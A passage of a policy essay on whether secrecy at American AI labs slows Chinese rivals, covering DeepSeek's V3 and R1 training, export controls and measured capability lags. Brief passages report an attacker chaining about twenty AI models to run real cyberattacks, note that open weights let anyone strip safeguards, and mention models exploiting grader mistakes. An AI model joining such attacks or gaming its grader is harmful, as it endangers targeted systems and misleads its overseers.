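Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, similarly said in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of the approaches were not new, but that combining them successfully was "a remarkable feat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said DeepSeek had new ideas and "built them on top of other people's work", according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. He meant this as praise for open research, but it also supports Aschenbrenner on one point, since work that American companies published helped a Chinese rival.

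DeepSeek's claims to be first are hard to judge. If OpenAI or Google had trained a very large model using 8-bit numbers in 2023, it might have told nobody. Some of DeepSeek's apparently new techniques may therefore be rediscoveries of American secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### How much computing power V3 needed

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For V3's main training run, that gives:

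6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 11.5 times as many as for V3. Yet DeepSeek reports that V3's base model was the strongest open base model available, especially in code and mathematics.

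This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Meta chose the simpler design because it makes training more stable, and unconfirmed reports from 2023 describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts. If DeepSeek had any advantage over the closed American labs, it was probably much smaller than 11.5 times.

Outsiders can at least check DeepSeek's figures for consistency. The company says the main run took 2.664 million chip hours, which, given the reported model size and amount of training data, means each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the chip's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth with 8-bit ones. These rates are ordinary, so the claim is believable. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers renting the chips for the final training at an assumed $2 per chip hour, and excludes earlier research and experiments.

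### The 130 days from o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, which *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) cites, OpenAI said that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model could produce a long internal chain of thought before responding. It also published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. As with GPT-4, OpenAI omitted the amounts of compute from the charts. It did not explain how it rewarded the model, which problems it used, or what it had tried without success.

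On 20 November, 69 days later, DeepSeek released a public preview of its own reasoning model, which was smaller than R1 according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model of its own about a week later. On day 130, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Moonshot AI published the method behind its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, at about the same time.

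By then OpenAI had replaced the preview with a stronger o1, and R1 roughly matched the December version. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores on AIME 2024 of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent, so R1 had not simply memorised old answers. DeepSeek had matched the reasoning skill that comes from reinforcement learning, but R1 scored 30.1 percent to o1's 47.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because its base model had less factual knowledge.

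OpenAI's silence delayed DeepSeek by less than 130 days. If OpenAI had published its method on launch day, DeepSeek would still have needed time to write the software, collect problems and train a model. Even a delay of the full 130 days would be equivalent to only about a 1.5-fold difference in compute, at Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress.

But OpenAI's lead was longer than 130 days, because it had the method before it had a product. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough because its model could solve school-level mathematics problems. If that project became o1, as later press reports suggested, about 14 months passed between the first results and R1. At the same rate, a 14-month lead is equivalent to having 3.8 times as much compute. For most of that time, rivals had only rumours that the approach worked.

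### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. It put V3's base model, before any other post-training, through this cycle 10,400 times:

1. The software picks 32 questions with known answers, such as competition mathematics problems and programming tasks.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer in a marked place.
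3. A program grades every answer. A mathematical result earns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not, while code has to pass a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for keeping to the format.
4. The software compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly, making the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

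For the comparison in step 4, the software subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward, leaving aside the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. A right answer to a hard problem therefore changes the model more than a right answer to an easy one.

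DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate, and the grading program does not assess the quality of the reasoning. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. This is probably because answers in which the model corrects its own errors are more often right, so the training favours checking.

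R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from the base model to make R1. It first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, which V3 and human annotators had produced by cleaning up R1-Zero's output. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 chip hours, about 5 percent of what V3 had needed. At the same rental rate, that comes to $294,000, so a company that already has a strong base model can apply the method cheaply.

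DeepSeek also described methods that had failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, an approach OpenAI researchers had written about in 2023. But steps were hard to define and check, and a model rewarded by another model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek also tried a form of tree search, which had helped Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. But a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and the search got stuck.

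In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. It saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. An American lab could have treated such failures as trade secrets, but DeepSeek published them, which saved its competitors from repeating them.

Moonshot developed much the same method. Its paper on Kimi k1.5 reports results comparable to o1's without step-by-step rewards or tree search. Two Chinese companies published the same simplification within days of each other, while OpenAI still had not explained how o1 worked.

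### How far anyone can verify that DeepSeek worked independently

A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, quotes his post. Chen also wrote that people were overreacting, especially about cost. He knows how OpenAI trained o1, and his remark did not help OpenAI, which told the Financial Times that same week that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. But he was judging from DeepSeek's paper, and he did not say which ideas he meant. OpenAI has never published o1's method, so nobody outside the company can compare it with DeepSeek's.

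In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In the supplement, DeepSeek repeats that V3's web data happened to contain answers from OpenAI's models. It adds that the data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, which contained many examples of reasoning. These examples enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. R1-Zero therefore built on what its base model had already learned from text, some of which OpenAI's models may have written.

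That text is unlikely to have included any of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, and even then OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from customers. DeepSeek's researchers also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

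One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be 100 percent sure of this. But he thought the evidence was fairly clear that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance, because the recipe seemed to work without OpenAI's examples when other labs tried to replicate it. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said DeepSeek's rebuttal was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication.

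DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's output. After about 10,000 steps, the model solved 22.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. The test shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without a reasoning model to copy. It doesn't prove that R1 itself was trained without o1's output, because R1 scored far higher than the test model.

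DeepSeek's researchers write that they conducted this experiment "prior to the launch" of o1, though in context they may mean only that Alibaba had released its model by then. If they ran the experiment before September 2024, DeepSeek was pursuing the right approach before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek certainly had the main tool by then, because it had published the comparison method of step 4 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview.

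None of this evidence rules out a leak of the idea itself. Replications show that the recipe works without OpenAI's data, but not where DeepSeek got the recipe. Someone from OpenAI could have told a friend at DeepSeek, in a single sentence, to reward correct final answers instead of grading the steps, and that would leave no trace in the training data.

Such a tip is possible but unlikely. If DeepSeek had received one, it would hardly have spent time on step-by-step rewards and tree search, though it could have invented those failures as a cover story. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace had never worked or studied outside China. Moonshot's similar result also suggests that any strong team could have found the idea. DeepSeek probably developed R1's method without OpenAI's private knowledge, though it benefited from OpenAI's public announcement.

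### What the announcement gave away

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote shortly after V3 came out that it is "(relatively) easy" to copy something you know works. International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI* quotes the remark. He was arguing that those who go first deserve credit, but he also described a limit on secrecy. OpenAI could not sell o1 without revealing that such a model was possible, even if it kept the training method secret.

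Imagine a lab that gives even odds that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning at all. It has ten versions of the idea to try, and if the idea is sound, exactly one of them works. After five failures, the odds that the idea is sound have fallen to one in three:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

If a lab has tried five of ten versions of a method and all five have failed, its head of research might reasonably move the team to something else. Once a competitor is selling a working model, the lab can conclude from the same five failures that the answer is among the other five versions. DeepSeek's early experiments on small models failed consistently. DeepSeek does not say when it ran them, but a company that had seen o1 had a good reason to try again with a bigger model.

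OpenAI revealed both that it had succeeded and that it had used reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, which told rivals roughly where to look. If that cut the versions of the method they had to consider from ten to two, and each took two months to test, the average search would fall from 11 months to 3. These figures are invented, but they show how a vague description could save rivals most of a year.

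Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that how hard an insight is to protect depends partly on its observability, meaning how easily outsiders can detect it. They give reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Keeping training details secret does much more to protect a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious sign in the finished model. For example, a customer who chats with V3 can't tell that DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic to train it.

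To hide that something is possible, a company has to keep the model and its results to itself. That means giving up revenue from the model, and employees may still talk, as the reports about Q* showed.

### Secrets that others soon found and secrets that lasted

Labs have come upon the same insight before. In December 2017, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported that a model's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grows. They found this in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws for language models in January 2020, and later used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's loss. OpenAI's researchers cited Baidu's paper, so their discovery was not fully independent. But a Chinese company had published a central part of the idea more than two years earlier, and it was OpenAI that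 used it to build GPT-3.

Cryptography provides a cleaner case, because the first discoverers worked in secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973. It lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the invention secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same system in 1977 and published it. GCHQ had the idea to itself for only four years, even though it could enforce secrecy far more strictly than any AI company and had announced no product that could give others a hint.

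Another secret from the same decade lasted much longer. In 1974, IBM engineers designing an encryption standard for the US government knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, at the request of the National Security Agency, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented the technique publicly 16 years later, in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had already known about it. We don't know whether Soviet codebreakers had also found it, so the case is better evidence of how long secrecy can hold back the public than of how long it can hold back a state.

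Few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s, and those who did had no idea that this method existed. By contrast, many well-funded teams were looking for the method behind reasoning models, and they knew that one must exist. The number of teams matters because the first to find it can end the secret for everybody by publishing.

But knowing that something is possible isn't always enough to reproduce it. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, has used secret mathematical methods in its Medallion fund since 1988. The fund reportedly earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees over its first three decades. Competitors have known for most of that time that such returns are possible, but none has publicly matched the record.

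This is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's comparison between AI labs and trading firms. Renaissance has only a few hundred employees, pays them very well to stay and sells no product that a competitor could query. Its advantage also seems to come from many small discoveries, which a competitor would have to make one by one. R1's central idea fits into a sentence, but a complete recipe for a frontier model may be more like Medallion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer no single figure for how long an insight stays valuable, noting that some give an advantage for only weeks and others might do so for years.

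We therefore can't infer from R1 how long a typical AI secret lasts. Rivals could see the insight behind it from outside, describe it briefly and test it automatically, and several companies were looking for it. A developer's less visible techniques for preparing data or keeping a long training run stable could take much longer to rediscover. The evidence is also biased, because the public has never heard of the techniques that nobody has rediscovered.

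### A recipe from the rival

Outside researchers had been working from the same clues as DeepSeek. Open-source developers spent months trying to reverse-engineer models like o1, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025). DeepSeek and Moonshot then published tested recipes for models of that quality. Google had previewed a reasoning model in December 2024, but like OpenAI, it had not published a recipe others could follow.

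Sun told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models so far in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. By September 2025, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had recorded 10.9 million downloads of R1. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting its work to review, which lets others check and improve the method.

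In this case, OpenAI's secrecy delayed a Chinese competitor by at most 130 days, and the public by about as long. The public got the method then only because DeepSeek chose to publish it. If DeepSeek had been as secretive as OpenAI, it would still have had the method, but university researchers would have had to find it themselves with far fewer chips. American scientists thus depended on a Chinese company's publication policy, which the company or its government could change at any time.

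DeepSeek's paper was also more useful to people who wanted to build reasoning models than to people who wanted to know about OpenAI's. It contains no information about which problems OpenAI trained o1 on, how much compute that took or what OpenAI rewarded. DeepSeek's disclosure about R1 itself was incomplete. The company revealed the training cost only in the Nature version, eight months after the January paper, and did not publish its training data with either version.

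## Why knowing the method does not give a rival the capability

A rival that learns how a developer trained its model still has to train its own. This is the best reply to the claim that secrecy fails because everything leaks, since a leak does little harm if the recipient can't use it. But it also weakens the case for secrecy, because a rival that can't use a stolen method couldn't have used a published one either.

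Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen method helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a thief can run stolen model weights immediately. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI used to adjust GPT-4's answers. A rival that had stolen it before publication would not have gained a working model, but it could have made each of its later models much more useful.

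### What a rival needs besides the method

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for about 54 days and published a detailed account of how it did so. Anyone can read the account, but few organisations can spare that many chips for two months, or the additional chips for trial runs.

A recipe also doesn't include the data. V3's training text was 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 59 terabytes at four bytes per token. Copying it would take 15 years at one megabit a second, the speed limit in the earlier example of stolen weights. A rival would do better to collect its own text from the web. Post-training data is much smaller and harder to replace, so it is a better target for theft, as the Mercor breach suggests.

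Engineers supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and can't fully put into words. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line quoted on the American defence policy website War on the Rocks. Rivals can hire people with this skill, but a large training run takes a team of them.

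A team that knows its training method well can still struggle when its hardware changes. DeepSeek built V3 on chips from the American company Nvidia. Switching to chips from the Chinese company Huawei for its next generation delayed training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The methods were DeepSeek's own, so it had no secrets to discover. An outsider working from stolen notes on unfamiliar chips would presumably do worse.

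### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

The best measurement of what a state gains from stolen know-how comes from the Cold War. Western countries restricted the sale of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany responded by spying on Western companies. By 1988 its foreign intelligence service had about 260 full-time staff working on science and technology and ran a network of informants, many of them mid-ranking engineers.

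A database of what these informants sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to test whether the spying had helped. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that arrived between 1970 and 1989, with keywords for each (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017, a working paper with the same title). They used the keywords to assign each piece to an industry. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, the output that the number of workers and the amount of capital do not explain, in both Germanies, and checked whether East Germany had gained ground on West Germany in the industries about which it had received the most information.

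ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), an American think tank's summary of Glitz and Meyersson's research, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information from spies narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. That increase is roughly the difference between a typical industry and a heavily targeted one. To check whether spies had simply concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, Glitz and Meyersson looked only at informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and separately at what happened when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave slightly larger effects.

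Glitz and Meyersson estimate that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower over the whole period without the spying. For example, if East Germany had been half as productive as West Germany, it would have been 43 percent as productive without its spies, so twenty years of espionage would have closed about an eighth of the gap. The working paper had found a much smaller overall effect, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. But it also found a large effect in electronics, where the gap in 1989 was 416 percent and would have been 562 percent without espionage.

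Two other findings about East German espionage matter more for AI. Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains, which fits Toner's description of secrets only a sentence long. The gains were also largest in the industries where East Germany was already closest to the West. This is consistent with absorptive capacity, since people who already do similar work can understand a stolen document and act on it. China's leading AI labs already do similar work, so this evidence suggests they would gain more from a stolen secret than almost anyone else.

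Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, working from the secret police's files, concluded that the programme ultimately failed because the secrecy of spying conflicts with the openness that good science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that research suffered but still count the programme as a success because it raised productivity. Chinese AI companies show little sign of the same problem. DeepSeek's published research suggests that it is still inventing things, though it may also have copied some.

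### Why copying a fighter jet is harder

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that modern weapons have become so complex that imitating them is much harder than it used to be. They compare Germany's attempt to match British battleships between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters a century later.

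China had many advantages that imperial Germany lacked, including foreign investment, far more trade and large-scale hacking, but it still struggled to build jet engines. Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade. He said its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers could not work out why.

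He explained that a stolen design may be out of date or leave out how to make the materials and fit the parts together. Very small errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld, can then ruin the result. He said that determination does not shorten the years of practice engineers need, in answer to political scientists, who often object that a sufficiently determined state will find a way.

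The history of stealth aircraft also shows that publication doesn't guarantee a capability. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how radar waves scatter from the edges of objects. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used a translation of it to design the first stealth aircraft in the 1970s. The Soviet Union had the theory first, and in its own language, but never fielded such an aircraft.

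The Gillis' example is now dated, however. By 2021 China was displaying stealth fighters with Chinese-made engines. Developing the engines took decades and cost a great deal, but the barrier only delayed China.

AI methods are much easier to copy than jet engines. A copied program is identical to the original, without the hidden flaws that a copied turbine blade may have. Mistakes in AI training are also less serious. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A failed training run wastes compute, but engineers can restart it from a saved copy. Researchers around the world were using R1's method within months of its publication.

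The comparison with jet engines fits chips better than training methods. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that such a machine is hard to build even from stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. China can therefore copy an AI method quickly but may wait years for the hardware needed to use it.

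### How many chips China has

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The figures below are estimates of the difference in supply by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and come from its *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute installed since 2022 | About 10 percent | 72 percent |
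| Share owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5 percent (all Chinese companies) | About 25 percent (Google alone) |
| AI compute produced in 2026 | Huawei: under 4 percent of Nvidia's output | Nvidia |
| Capacity of a major data centre | Huawei's Horinger site: 7 percent of Colossus 2 | SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest |

The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

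Chinese factories can't make up the shortage soon. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Without foreign supplies of this memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

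Legal imports have added little. In 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. But in July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official still called exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also restricting imports. When it began admitting some H200s in August, each company still had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

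Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of this generation of chips in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, while Google has the equivalent of about 5 million.

Chinese companies have partly got around the shortage by renting American chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in South-East Asian data centres, which the controls did not cover because they applied to sales, not remote use. On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to close this gap. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect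 access* (2026).

Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences. It is too early to know how much compute Chinese companies will lose.

### Whether scarce chips make secrets worth more or less

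A lab with few chips may be unable to use what it steals, which makes secrecy less important. But such a lab also badly needs methods that save compute, so it becomes more important to keep those methods secret.

We can compare the two using a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

A method that doubles efficiency has the same value as doubling the number of chips. An American lab without the method can buy more chips, but a Chinese lab often can't at any price. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to want these methods because, as Lohn points out, they compete largely by offering cheap models that are good enough for most customers.

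Anthropic argues that discovering better algorithms takes a lot of compute, because labs have to run many experiments. A competitor's list of failed experiments may therefore be most useful to a lab with too few chips to run them itself.

Theft can't make up for the whole shortage, however, because stolen methods can only bring a rival level with the leader in efficiency. Suppose a Chinese lab is one year behind on methods, and that it has 7.2 times less compute than an American lab, the ratio of the two countries' shares since 2022. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model of given ability about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more exact figure from the same line of research, 3.22, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.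 The lab's total disadvantage in effective compute is then:

3.22 × 7.2 ≈ 23

If the rival lab stole every method the American lab had, its disadvantage would fall from 23-fold to 7.2-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, this would close 37 percent of the gap, or between 18 and 49 percent given the uncertainty in the rate. The lab would gain a lot from the theft, but more than half the gap would remain. The calculation is rough because a country's total compute doesn't determine how much one company can devote to one model.

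Some methods are also useful only to labs with enough chips to train large models. DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning failed on small models, so a lab that could train only small models would have gained little from knowing OpenAI's method. But DeepSeek had enough chips for larger models, and so do China's other leading companies.

The chip shortage may also have made some American secrets redundant. Chinese engineers have had to find their own ways to save compute, such as processing many customers' requests in large batches, as SemiAnalysis notes. If they have already found a technique, stealing the American version adds nothing. But the shortage probably makes efficiency secrets more valuable to the leading Chinese labs overall, because they have enough chips to use nearly any method but not enough to forgo the savings.

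### Adversaries that cannot train frontier models

According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs working on frontier AI. Russia, Iran and North Korea have capable intelligence services and hackers but no such labs. Criminal groups have neither the chips nor the staff to train a large model.

| Adversary | Could it use a frontier training recipe? | What would help it most |
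|---|---|---|
| China's leading labs | Yes, though with fewer chips | Efficiency methods, records of failed experiments |
| Russia | Only for models well behind the frontier | Published recipes, open or stolen weights |
| Iran and North Korea | Hardly | Open or stolen weights |
| Criminal groups | No | Open or stolen weights, cheap ways to improve them |

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model's weights occupy about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on 16 of those chips. Iran could obtain 16 chips much more easily than 2,048, and it doesn't have to steal the weights because DeepSeek publishes them. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

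The choice between "state adversaries" and "only the public" leaves out the many states that can spy but can't train a frontier model. Secrecy might delay these states more than it delays China. For example, few researchers from American labs would take a job in North Korea, and the country is unlikely to rediscover a method that it has no chips to test. North Korea's hackers are very good at theft, but a stolen method for training a frontier model would do little for the country directly.

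A rival that can't use a stolen method could still sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a thief might pass an insight to someone with the means to use it. A lab that wants to keep a method from China therefore also has to keep it from countries that can't use it themselves, such as North Korea.

They also point out that some insights need very little compute. Techniques for adjusting a finished model, or for getting it to work through a task in steps, could let a small team get much more out of a public model. Lohn describes how a Chinese attacker combined about twenty of Anthropic's models, each with its own role, to carry out real cyberattacks with ordinary hacking tools. The attacker needed access to the models and a good way of organising them, but didn't need to know how to train them. Secrecy about such techniques could hold back the middle group, because its members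 could otherwise use them at once.

Secrecy may also affect how soon these groups can train models of their own. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019. A project that once needed 44 chips would then need only one. If compute requirements keep falling at the recent rate, by a factor of 3.22 a year, a state with a thirtieth of the compute it needs for today's best models would have enough in about three years. But the requirement falls only for those who learn the new methods. If every developer kept them secret, the state would have to find them itself or wait much longer.

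Some developers publish their training details. In November 2025 Sber, a bank controlled by the Russian state, released a 702-billion-parameter model that uses a mixture of experts and the compressed attention memory that DeepSeek had published. American secrecy could not prevent this, because a Chinese company had already disclosed the methods. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If they also stopped publishing their methods, American secrecy would hold back countries such as Russia much more.

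### How automated research may change the value of secrets

AI models do a growing share of the work of developing new models, which could weaken some of the barriers that keep a rival from using a leaked method. A rival without experienced engineers might have AI agents write the software, watch the training run and diagnose its failures. The rival would still need chips, and more of them, because the agents run on chips too.

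Automation may also make tacit knowledge easier to steal. An AI agent can help with a task only if it has the information it needs in a form it can read, so companies are writing down what their engineers used to keep in their heads. Lohn warns that this increases the share of an organisation's "secret sauce" that a hacker can collect. Carter's remark about knowledge that nobody can write down is less reassuring when companies have reason to write down as much as possible.

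Automating AI research makes secrecy more valuable if it speeds up the leader more than the rival. When efficiency improves 3.22-fold a year, a rival six months behind on methods needs 1.8 times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. If automation doubles the leader's pace, a rival still six months behind needs 3.2 times as much. But if automation also lets the rival rediscover the leader's methods in three months instead of six, the rival again needs 1.8 times as much, and secrecy gives the leader the same advantage as before.

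Anthropic expects the leader to benefit more, since the lab with the most compute can run the most automated researchers, which find better ways to use that compute. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it supports tighter chip controls, but the reasoning is sound if research depends heavily on experiments. In that case, a rival short of chips would fall further behind on methods each year and have more to gain from stealing them.

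A rival might gain even more from stealing the automated researcher itself. Stolen weights normally become outdated, but if the model can do research, a thief with enough chips could use it to develop new methods.

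## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much secrecy explains

Most measurements put the best Chinese models two to ten months behind the best American ones. This capability lag is the time between the leader's released models reaching a certain level and a rival's models reaching it. If American secrecy had left Chinese labs years behind on methods, the lag ought to be longer.

### How researchers measure the lag

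Epoch AI has the longest series of comparisons between Chinese and American models, running since 2023 and based on a single score that combines many tests. Its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same score to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons largely overlap because the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

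CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It then draws one trend line for American models and another for Chinese models, and measures the gap between them in months.

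Two studies measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), matches each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

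*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures the time from the first day a closed model on general sale had scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Source | Published | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese against American, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
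| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Open-weight against closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

### Why one model can be six weeks or five months behind

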